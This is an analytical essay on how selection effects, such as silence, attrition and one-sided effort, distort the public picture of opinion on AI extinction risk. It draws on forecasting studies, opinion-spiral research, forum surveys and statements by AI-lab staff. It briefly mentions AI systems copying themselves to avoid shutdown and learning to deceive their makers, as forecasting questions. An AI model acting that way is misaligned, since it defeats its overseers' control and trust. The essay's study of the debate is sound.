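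The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. Skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they tried to summarize each other's views and suggest questions whose answers might change their minds. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

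| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

(One more skeptic's forecast rose only because of a typing error in the initial forecast.) The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to 20, and only the worried group moved much. Little of that movement came from the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

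At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments. Skeptics mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence. Worried participants wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for extinction risk rests mostly on theory. Each list matched the arguments the other side gave for its own view. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and the researchers acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer.

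These skeptics had therefore heard the case in detail, could repeat it, and still put the risk at around one in a thousand. That counts against the idea that skeptics haven't engaged with the argument. They also spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the worried group, although they had extra reading. At least some skeptics will stay to the end if someone pays them.

The result is much weaker evidence of how many AI researchers would be convinced if they heard all the arguments. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone the earlier tournament had persuaded to give an estimate of 1% or more was not eligible as a skeptic, so months of argument had probably already failed to persuade the skeptics who took part. The worried participants were recommended as good advocates for their side, and such people are unlikely to change their minds. With 11 people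 in each group, a few different recruits could also have changed the medians.

### Where the two sides parted

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100 (a median of 90% among skeptics and 88% among worried participants). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for skeptics and 40% for the worried. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

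The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also reports that worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. If this difference is common among AI researchers, the people who drop out at each step would mostly be those who distrust this kind of argument, as in the example with a receptive half and a distrustful half. People who reached the end would be unusually comfortable with such reasoning, whether or not it is reliable.

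Participants disagreed about which side had the long argument. Several skeptics said that extinction would require many unlikely steps. One worried participant replied, in effect, that avoiding extinction would also require many things to go right. Someone who starts from that view sees the skeptics' case as the one that depends on many uncertain steps.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) mapped the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast and looked for the central disagreement in each debate. Like the adversarial collaboration, it found that people differed mainly in their forecasts and in their ideas of how intelligence and control work, and less in their moral values. The speakers were prominent enough to be podcast guests, so this method, too, misses anyone who lost interest early.

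The collaboration also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. Skeptics said they would respond much more to demonstrations of dangerous behavior than to theory, which suggests that some people who leave a long argument may return when there is something to observe.

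For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new information. That sign is unreliable in a group that doubters tend to leave, because a member who loses confidence in the argument may stop coming to discussions, and the remaining members then see no one change their mind.

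## Why people with unpopular views stay silent

Doubters can stay in a group and keep their doubts to themselves, and anyone who judges the group by what its members say will miss them. The best-known account of why doubters keep quiet is the spiral of silence, a theory that the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974.

### How the spiral turns

In *The Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann starts by assuming that most people fear isolation and care more about avoiding it than about their own judgment. She makes an exception for a stubborn minority, like the roughly one in five participants in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments who trusted their own eyes when everyone else gave a wrong answer.

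People fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions are safe to express. They notice which views they hear most often, how confidently others voice them and which seem to be gaining ground. On subjects outside their own lives, they rely almost entirely on the mass media to judge this. The expected trend matters more than current support, so people with a minority view may speak freely if that minority seems to be growing.

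People are more willing to voice a view when they think it is winning than when they think it is losing. They judge this partly by what they hear others say, so the view voiced more often comes to seem more common than it is. Its opponents then lose more confidence and speak even less, and the process repeats. Noelle-Neumann cites Tocqueville's account of eighteenth-century France, where people who still held the old faith joined the crowd against it for fear of being the only ones.

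To test whether people speak less when they feel outnumbered, her institute asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. In August 1972 the subject was whether the country was moving toward socialism. Among people who thought it was, 229 welcomed the change and 388 saw it as a danger. Of those who welcomed it, 53% said they would join the conversation, compared with 28% of those who feared it. The people who feared socialism were therefore 63% of this group but only 47% of those willing to speak (about 109 of 230).

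Noelle-Neumann checked whether a difference in political interest explained the gap, and found a similar gap among interested and uninterested people. But young people were more willing to talk about such subjects (42% of those under 30, against 27% of those aged 60 or more), and she did not compare the two sides within age groups. If the people who welcomed socialism were younger, age may explain part of the gap.

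The theory also failed on two of her twelve subjects, where minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majorities against them. She attributes this to a "hard core" of people who have accepted isolation, which can be all that remains of a losing side after a long struggle. AI skeptics may have a similar hard core. Famous skeptics such as Yann LeCun keep speaking whatever the prevailing opinion, so their prominence is weak evidence of how freely their colleagues speak.

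### A majority that looks like a minority

Suppose a group has 60 skeptics and 40 believers, who think AI could well cause a catastrophe. Everyone speaks in the first round. After that, the believers always speak, while each skeptic speaks with a probability equal to the skeptics' share of speakers in the previous round.

| Round | Skeptics who speak | Believers who speak | Skeptics' share of speakers |
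|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 36 | 40 | 47% |
| 3 | 28 | 40 | 42% |
| 4 | 25 | 40 | 38% |
| Eventually | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The decline stops at 20 because 20 skeptics are a third of the 60 speakers, and a third of all 60 skeptics is again 20. Skeptics are 60% of the group but now only a third of the speakers, although nobody has changed their mind. Believers are three times as likely to speak as skeptics, the same ratio as in the survey of 1,000 researchers that opened this report.

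Under this rule, the number of skeptics who still speak always settles at the number of skeptics minus the number of believers. In a group of 80 skeptics and 20 believers, 60 skeptics would keep speaking, so skeptics would appear to make up 75% of the group instead of 80%. In an evenly divided group, all the skeptics would eventually fall silent.

The result depends on the believers' determination to speak. If they followed the same rule as the skeptics, the skeptics' share of speakers would rise from 60% to 69%, then 77%, and keep rising until the believers fell silent. The spiral would then exaggerate the skeptics' real majority instead of hiding it. A majority goes quiet only if the other side is more willing to speak regardless of the climate of opinion, or seems to be winning.

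### Silence, pretense and mistaken beliefs about others

Some people go further than silence and misstate their views, which Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In Kuran's account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on their reputation against the discomfort of pretending. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so many people pretend. If half of the 40 silent skeptics in the example said they were worried, 60 people would sound worried and 20 would sound skeptical, so skeptics would appear to be a quarter of those who spoke.

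Either silence or pretense can cause pluralistic ignorance. If the 60 skeptics judged the group by its speakers, most of them would wrongly conclude that they were in the minority. But people can also hide their views even when they know what others think. An employee may know that all her colleagues agree with her and still keep quiet because of the boss.

Kuran used his theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Imagine ten employees who all think their company is reckless. The first will say so alone, the second will once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. When the first speaks, the other nine eventually follow. If the second had needed two people to speak first, the first would have remained alone. Private opinion is the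 same in both cases, so we can't infer from a sudden burst of agreement that people have changed their minds, or from silence that they are content.

### How strong the effect is

Tests of the spiral of silence theory mostly find a small effect. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies in 1997 and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to voice it. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was much stronger, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbors about issues they experience directly.

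Converting these correlations into selection ratios makes it easier to judge how much they matter. Suppose half of a group think the others agree with them, and half of the group speaks up. A correlation of 0.10 then means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who don't, a ratio of 1.2. If 60% of a group were skeptics who felt outnumbered and the rest felt supported, skeptics would make up about 55% of those who spoke. At a correlation of 0.34, the figures are 67% and 33%, a ratio of 2, and skeptics would make up about 43% of those who spoke.

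A small correlation can correspond to a large ratio when few people speak. If only a tenth of the group speaks up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 13% of those who feel supported speak and 7% of those who don't, a ratio of 1.9. If the 60% majority felt unsupported, it would then look like a 45% minority. It is unclear whether the correlation stays at 0.10 when speaking is that rare, since these studies mostly asked people whether they would speak, not whether they had.

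Readers can easily overestimate how much expected agreement encourages people to speak. *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014) reports a much-cited 2013 survey that asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. It says that people who thought their coworkers agreed with them were 2.92 times "more likely" to join a conversation at work, but that number is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If half of the people without such support would join in, the ratio implies that 74% of those with it would, which is about one and a half times the share. The equivalent odds ratios were 1.91 on Facebook, 1.90 at a family dinner and 1.42 at a restaurant with friends.

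The same survey suggests that people who are quiet in person rarely open up online. While 86% of respondents would discuss the leaks in at least one face-to-face setting, only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users would post about them on those sites. Of the 14% who were unwilling to talk in person, only 0.3% would post. People who had strong feelings or thought they knew a lot were more willing to speak, so the people heard most often on a subject are probably more certain than the rest.

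Critics disagree about whether the effect is small or the tests are poor. Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, point out that most studies measured opinion at a single moment, although the spiral develops over time, and that many asked about hypothetical conversations instead of recording real ones. They also cite a review of 32 studies, 28 of which ignored the timing of the test or got it wrong. One of the few exceptions is *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, in which Matthes surveyed people about unemployment three times and found support for the theory's claim about change over time.

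Surveys taken at one time also can't show which way the cause runs. People who talk a lot about their opinions may attract friends who agree, or may assume that others think as they do (the false consensus effect). Either would produce a positive correlation even if no one were afraid to speak. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect in general and a larger one among people who know each other well, a setting closer to a small research community or a company.

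### Worried staff at AI companies

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". He is describing a mild form of preference falsification, in which people speak but tone down their views. If he is right, the companies' leaders appear less worried in public than they are.

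Colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo wrote that staff at major AI companies replied as if they "had been holding it in". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, the chain reaction Kuran describes.

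This was at most a partial break in the silence, because many of these views were already public. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that serious industry leaders were "on record" as believing human extinction was possible. Paul Christiano, who also backed the warning (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026), had worked on the problem for a decade. The posts and replies may have made an existing view much more widely heard without showing that many people had changed what they were willing to say.

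The replies can't show how common the view is. An Anthropic employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to say so under a post with more than 100 million views, minutes or hours after the head of alignment had agreed with it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, some at effectively zero.

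Staff have reasons to be careful about what they say. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so the warning cost him money. He kept his stake in OpenAI. Someone who criticizes an employer and stays also risks losing promotions and friends. But alarm may help a company as well as hurt it. Axios reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of stressing the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favors them. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, and his denial is more believable than an executive's would be because he gave up the shares.

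Others attacked Coxon for giving no evidence of specific wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, shares that criticism but thinks the lack of detail may help, since other researchers may now feel able to voice their unease without proving it. In Kuran's terms, Coxon may have lowered the number of people who must speak out before the next person is willing to.

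### Skeptics among worried colleagues

The pressure can also work against skeptics where most people around them are worried about AI risk. Coxon thought that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well, while staff at OpenAI had not fully taken them in. If so, the unpopular opinion at Anthropic is that extinction is far-fetched. If Marks is right about seniority, the managers of an employee who holds that opinion are probably more worried than anyone else at the company. The same reasoning applies to a nonprofit or an online community that exists to reduce AI risk, where members may depend on one another for jobs, grants and friends. Matthes and colleagues found the strongest effect in this kind of setting.

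There is very little direct evidence that skeptics in such places keep quiet. The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop overestimated how many of their peers expected AGI soon, as they might if skeptics were staying silent. But they could also have overestimated because people who expect AGI soon talk more, even if nobody else felt pressure to be silent. And someone who expects AGI later isn't necessarily a skeptic about the danger.

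A few people refuse to give a number. *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong post, explains why its writer decided to politely decline to state a p(doom) in public, at least until there was room to separate the different things people mean by doom. Lists of published probabilities leave out such people, and a refusal alone doesn't show whether the missing number would be high or low. This writer's reason was not fear of disapproval, so silence doesn't always mean hidden dissent.

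### What 1,171 signatures can and cannot show

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff at several leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow that progress. By July 29 the statement had 1,171 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

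John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it, know that others share it, and know that the others know this. A thousand researchers who would each accept a slowdown if rivals did the same can't act on that until they learn about one another. A public list of names is a better way to achieve this than an anonymous survey, which wouldn't show who else had agreed.

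A list of signatures is a poor measure of agreement because it doesn't show how many people could have signed and gives opponents no way to register disagreement. If 10,000 people could have signed, the 1,171 signatures could mean that 2,000 agreed and 59% of them signed, or that 9,000 agreed and 13% of them signed. The count rose from 1,134 on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to more than 1,300 by September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), but the increase may show only that more people had heard of the statement.

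Other people could also see who signed. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so staff who signed were agreeing with their employers, and in some teams not signing may have drawn more attention than signing. A critic like Coxon usually faces the opposite pressure.

The signers also meant different things by signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, the world should be intentional about how it arrives. Stan stresses that the statement was not a call to stop or slow down now. A skeptic who thinks extinction absurd could want governments to have that option. Still, at least 1,171 people were willing to sign the request, which refutes the claim that only a few activists want it.

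### Drawing out hidden views

Secret ballots let people express unpopular views without an audience, provided they believe nobody can trace their answers. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, most polls predicted that the Sandinista president, Daniel Ortega, would win, but the opposition candidate, Violeta Chamorro, won easily. In an experiment during the campaign, Katherine Bischoping and Howard Schuman had interviewers record answers with pens that carried Sandinista slogans, opposition slogans or neither. Chamorro led only among people whose interviewer held an opposition pen. The neutral pen did not reassure people, presumably because they suspected that a pollster without a visible allegiance worked for the government. An AI company that polled its own staff might have the same problem, even if it kept the answers anonymous.

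**List experiments** let people answer a sensitive question honestly without revealing their individual answers. In the 1990s, James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens read a list of three things, such as a higher gasoline tax, to a random half of a sample of Americans and asked how many made them angry, but not which. The other half heard the same list plus a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. White Southerners gave an average of 1.95 for the three-item list and 2.37 for the four-item list. The difference of 0.42 implies that the fourth item angered about 42% of them.

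A pollster could give AI researchers a list of professional opinions, ask how many they agree with, and add "warnings about human extinction are exaggerated" to the list for half of them. Inside an AI company, the extra item might be "my employer should slow down". This method is less precise than asking directly. If answers typically vary by about one item, a list experiment with as many respondents as the 2023 AI Impacts survey would have a margin of error of about seven points, compared with two for a direct question. The method can detect skepticism among people who would otherwise soften their answers, but not among those who don't take the survey.

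**Asking people to predict others' answers** is a different approach. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) call an answer "surprisingly popular" if more people give it than respondents on average predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and predict that 80% will agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect many people to get this wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes. On average, the 100 people predict that 23.5% will say no. In fact 35% do, so no is surprisingly popular, and it is correct even though most people said yes.

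The method finds the truth in such cases because people who know the right answer also know about the common mistake. We have no reason to expect this with AI risk, since each side thinks it understands the other's error. But the gap between actual and predicted answers still measures how badly a group misjudges itself. If the 100 people in the silence example voted in secret, 60 would turn out to be skeptics, but if they had judged the group by its speakers, they would have predicted about 33. That 27-point gap would suggest that skeptics are heard less than their numbers warrant, and a gap in the other direction would suggest the same of the worried.

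Correcting people's mistakes about what others think can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, when few Saudi women worked outside the home. In private, 87% said that women should be allowed to, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure, then had all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Several months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

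The experiment worked because the researchers had counted the views of everyone in the room. Nobody has done that for AI researchers. Telling researchers what their colleagues think would correct their beliefs only if the figure were right. The pollster in the opening example, who reports that 67% are worried when 40% are, ran an honest survey but would still discourage skeptics from speaking up.

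## Who writes about AI risk on forums

More people learn what others think about AI risk from posts than from surveys. Much of the long-form argument appears on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A view becomes prominent there only if people who hold it find the site, keep reading, start writing and win votes.

Each stage can favor one side slightly, and these advantages multiply. Suppose 40% of potentially interested people are worried and the rest are skeptical, and the worried are 1.5 times as likely as skeptics to get through each of the four stages. They are then about 5 times as likely (1.5⁴) to get through all four, so they will write about 77% of the prominent posts.

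### From reader to writer

LessWrong users have run an unofficial survey of themselves in most years since 2009. The 2023 survey drew 558 responses. Of the respondents who said how they had found the site, 29% named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Another 16% came from the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, and only 1% from a favorable news story. People who like Yudkowsky's fiction don't necessarily agree with him about extinction, but people who strongly dislike his way of arguing are probably scarce on the site even before any discussion of AI.

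Sarah (2024), a member of the team that runs the EA Forum, published usage figures for the year to September 4, 2023:

| EA Forum users | Number | Share of logged-in users |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in during the year | 13,700 | 100% |
| Active on at least 10 days | 5,700 | 42% |
| Wrote a comment | 4,400 | 32% |
| Active in two-thirds of all weeks | 1,700 | 12% |
| Active on two-thirds of all days | 388 | 3% |

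About half the traffic came from people who weren't logged in, so Sarah estimates the total readership at 20,000 to 30,000. The site had 4,400 commenters, or 15–22% of those readers. She also lists 171 people who wrote a post, which looks too low for a site with that many commenters, and she says she did not double-check the analysis.

A few of the people who write on forums get much of the attention. LessWrong users earn karma when others vote for their posts and comments. The 207 people who reported their karma in the 2024 survey had a median of 89 and a mean of 1,161, and the five with more than 10,000 held at least a fifth of the total. Matt Brooks, who analyzed EA Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 with two colleagues, ranked authors by how much discussion their posts attracted. Vasco Grilo, one of the top-ranked authors, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place.

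Heavy posters don't necessarily shift a forum's discussion toward worry about AI. Grilo, for example, often writes about comparing the welfare of animals and humans, and in July 2025 "nematode" was a more popular keyword on the EA Forum than "existential risk".

Most people who stay quiet seem to have ordinary reasons. In a random selection of comments from the EA Forum's 2023 user survey, people mentioned lack of time, the language barrier, posts too technical for newcomers and a feeling that they had nothing worthwhile to add. Reasons like these need not keep one side of the AI risk debate quieter than the other.

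Forum readers who never write may be slightly easier to persuade than those who do, so any slant among the writers may influence these readers at least as much. On a scale from 1 to 7, EA Forum users who had never posted or commented rated how much the site had changed their thinking on important topics at 4.1 on average, compared with 3.7 among other users.

### What readers think and what they vote for

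The forums' surveys describe their core users better than their readers. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 27% of respondents had written a post that made the front page, but the organizer did not believe this was true of users in general. The EA Forum's survey also overrepresented committed users. About 79% of its 609 respondents reported considerable or high engagement with effective altruism, compared with 49% in a separate survey of the movement. The research group Rethink Priorities adjusted the results for posting, commenting, frequency of visits, engagement and gender, but it could not adjust for the views of people who had visited the forum and left.

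The two most recent LessWrong surveys did not ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so they can't be used to compare ordinary users' p(doom) with the figures in prominent posts. They did include some related questions. The 2023 survey asked users to rate, from 1 to 10, whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy in AI alignment content. Of those who answered, 60% gave at least 7 and 20% gave 4 or less. In 2024, 47% said they did not belong to the AI alignment community, 24% said they did, and the rest chose "sorta". The site's readers are therefore more divided about its main subject than a visitor to the front page might guess, and the surveys missed anyone whom the AI posts had driven away.

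Prominent writers may expect powerful AI sooner than ordinary users do. In both surveys, the median date for the "singularity", roughly the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, was 2040, and a quarter of respondents said 2060 or later. The main theme in an AI-written summary of the EA Forum's January 2025 discussions, produced for Brooks's project, was a widespread shift toward earlier dates for AGI. But AGI could arrive years before a singularity, so the gap may come partly from the different definitions.

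Voting decides which posts most readers see. Both forums give users with more karma stronger votes, so people whose writing has been popular have extra influence over what becomes popular next. LessWrong lets users vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which makes it easier to reward a good argument they disagree with.

Critics can do well under this system. In mid-2025 a long critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, earned 372 points on LessWrong, and Brooks's summary for June 2025 mentions a "devastatingly popular" critique of such models on the EA Forum. Both were about how soon powerful AI will arrive, so their popularity doesn't show how the forums would treat an equally good case that extinction is far-fetched.

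Alejandro Botas, one of Brooks's colleagues, had AI models grade the quality of reasoning in about a quarter of the EA Forum's posts since 2024. Posts with better grades tended to have higher karma, and the link was stronger when more capable models did the grading. Botas takes this as a sign that the grades measure something real. The same result can't show that karma rewards quality, because he used karma to check the grades. A fairer test would have outsiders pick equally good posts for and against worrying about AI, then compare the votes those posts received.

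### When the moderates leave

People who leave a forum can change it as much as people who join. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the observation that cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expected Armageddon in 1975 and survived as a group when it did not come. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance: people who have given up a great deal for a belief strengthen it rather than admit the sacrifice was pointless.

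Yudkowsky's alternative explanation is that the group's membership changes. The doubters, who had been restraining the zealots, leave first. The average commitment of those who remain then goes up, even if nobody has become more committed. He calls this evaporative cooling, after a way of cooling a gas by letting its most energetic atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

Departures can also cause further departures. Suppose a forum has 100 members, 20 at each of five values of p(doom): 1%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. The average is 36%. Members leave when the average is more than 30 points above their own figure. The 20 who say 1% leave first, which raises the average to 45%. That is now too high for the people at 10%, and when they leave, the average reaches 57%, even though no one has changed their mind.

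This happens only if disagreement drives out one side more than the other. If members also left when the average was more than 30 points below their own figure, the 20 people at 90% would leave along with those at 1%, and the average would settle at 30%. A university department could also lose its few worried members by making them feel ridiculous, and so look less worried than the field as a whole.

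The evidence for evaporative cooling is mostly anecdotal. Cognitive dissonance explains the cults Yudkowsky describes about as well, and cults that dissolved after a failed prophecy are easy to overlook. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) says that groups can polarize further when members who reject their direction leave. But he mainly discusses polarization without departures, in which people who discuss a question with like-minded others usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. A forum that grows more worried about AI may therefore have lost its moderates, become more extreme through discussion, or learned something about AI.

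To separate these explanations, someone would have to record members' views and then track down those who left. The LessWrong surveys can't do this. Responses fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024, but the number depends heavily on how much the organizer advertises, so it is a poor measure of how many people left.

### Who develops the arguments

Selection can affect which arguments get developed, as well as which people take part. In an EA Forum post, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. One reason was that a small, intelligent community had spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into the case against. Sempere is not a skeptic himself, since his own estimate was around 10%.

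Sempere quotes a Samotsvety colleague who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics, the defense of the faith by argument. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on rebutting its defenders, so a fair-minded reader new to the subject finds that believers have an answer to every common objection. Similarly, someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in a million will probably work on something else. If a worried person asked for reasons, the skeptic would offer a rough argument with a known reply, but might have developed a much better argument after years of work.

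Pay partly explains the difference in effort. In the discussion that followed, Sempere pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employed Rob Bensinger in research communications, while no institute for skepticism about AI paid anyone to argue against him. Sempere did not accuse anyone of hiding evidence. He thought one-sided arguments could accumulate without a conspiracy, as medieval philosophers' many proofs of God's existence had.

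Bensinger replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. He wrote that people probably assert eleven-syllable sentences slightly more often than twelve-syllable ones, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a particular sentence is true. He thought that after decades of debate, readers could usually find the main arguments on both sides with a little more searching and assess them directly.

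He also disputed the direction of the pressure. Far more people work in machine learning than on AI risk, and he thought they had reasons to play down the danger or ignore it. MIRI began as an attempt to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Bensinger, its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, lost interest as it grew more pessimistic, so its pessimism cost it money, at least in its early years.

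Bensinger's best argument is about diminishing returns. Even if ten times as much work went into reasons to worry as into reasons to relax, he wrote, this would matter less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. A simple model partly supports him. Suppose how convincing an argument looks is pure chance, following a bell curve, and each side presents the best one it has found:

| Arguments the smaller side has tried | Arguments the larger side has tried | Larger side's advantage, in standard deviations |
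|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 |

The advantage shrinks slowly as the debate matures, and a side with ten times the effort still looks better after thousands of attempts. The advantage matters more when readers are worse at judging arguments. They make few mistakes about a mathematical proof that an expert has checked, and probably many about what a superintelligent system would want. Sempere made a similar distinction, saying that experiments and proofs would still change his mind but that loose arguments would do so much less.

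Some readers already allow for selection. In a comment on the post, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization linked to effective altruism, described taking worried experts' estimates, lowering them because of concerns like Sempere's, and ending up near 5%. Anyone who lowers that 5% again for the same reason will correct twice. The commenter also noted that this habit gives worried people a reason to exaggerate, though another user saw no sign of this.

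### Arguments that people keep to themselves

Selection could also make the danger look smaller than it is. An EA Forum user pointed out that some of the best evidence for high risk would be a demonstration that a deadly AI is easier to build than people think. Anyone who had worked this out would have good reason not to publish it, since it would help someone build such an AI. People who base their p(doom) on published arguments would then underestimate the risk.

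This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how many such arguments exist, if any. Researchers can also share a conclusion while keeping the argument for it secret. If many had persuasive reasons they could not share, we would expect some to give high probabilities without a full explanation. Some do, but they would also do this if they were overconfident.

The same user warned against counting repeated opinions as independent ones. If ten people say that AI will probably kill everyone, nine of them may have heard it from the tenth. This mistake is easy to make on forums, because agreement with a popular post looks like many separate judgments.

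### How much silence should count

When an argument about AI risk has gone unrefuted on a forum for a year, its supporters may take that as a sign that it is sound. The strength of that sign depends on how often critics refute bad arguments. Suppose critics publicly rebut 30% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones. Then 70% of unsound arguments and 90% of sound ones go unanswered, so silence multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. A reader who initially thought the argument had a 50% chance of being sound should raise that only to 56%.

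If critics rebutted 10% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, silence would multiply the odds that an argument is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 82%. A 30% rebuttal rate for unsound arguments seems closer to the truth when an argument comes late in a long chain, because most of the people who would object stopped reading earlier. A rebuttal is stronger evidence than silence at either rate, dividing the odds by 3 at 30% and by 8 at 80%, before the reader considers whether the rebuttal is any good.

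Many unanswered arguments can be weaker evidence that the arguments are sound than one unanswered argument. Suppose there is an even chance that capable critics read a forum. If they do, they rebut 80% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones; if they don't, nobody rebuts anything. One unanswered argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by about 1.6. If the forum has ten arguments, either all sound or all unsound, and none has drawn a rebuttal, the odds that they are sound are multiplied by only about 1.35. Critics reading the forum would probably have objected to at least one of the ten even if all were sound, so the lack of any rebuttal is mostly evidence that no critics were reading.

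### Paying for criticism

Prizes could make critics more likely to respond, which would make the remaining silence more informative. In 2022 the EA Forum ran a contest for criticism of effective altruism in general, which drew more than 300 entries and awarded $20,000 to each of the three top winners. One winner reviewed an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The others wrote about uncertainty in estimates of what charities achieve and about the ethics of creating new people, so the contest did little to test the case that AI is dangerous.

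In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest asked for essays on how soon AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. More than 100 people or teams entered, and six winners shared $225,000. Most of the winners argued for later dates or lower risk. One essay used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and another put the chance that AI systems would learn to deceive their makers by default at below 1%. This is good evidence that serious skeptical arguments exist and that worried judges will reward them.

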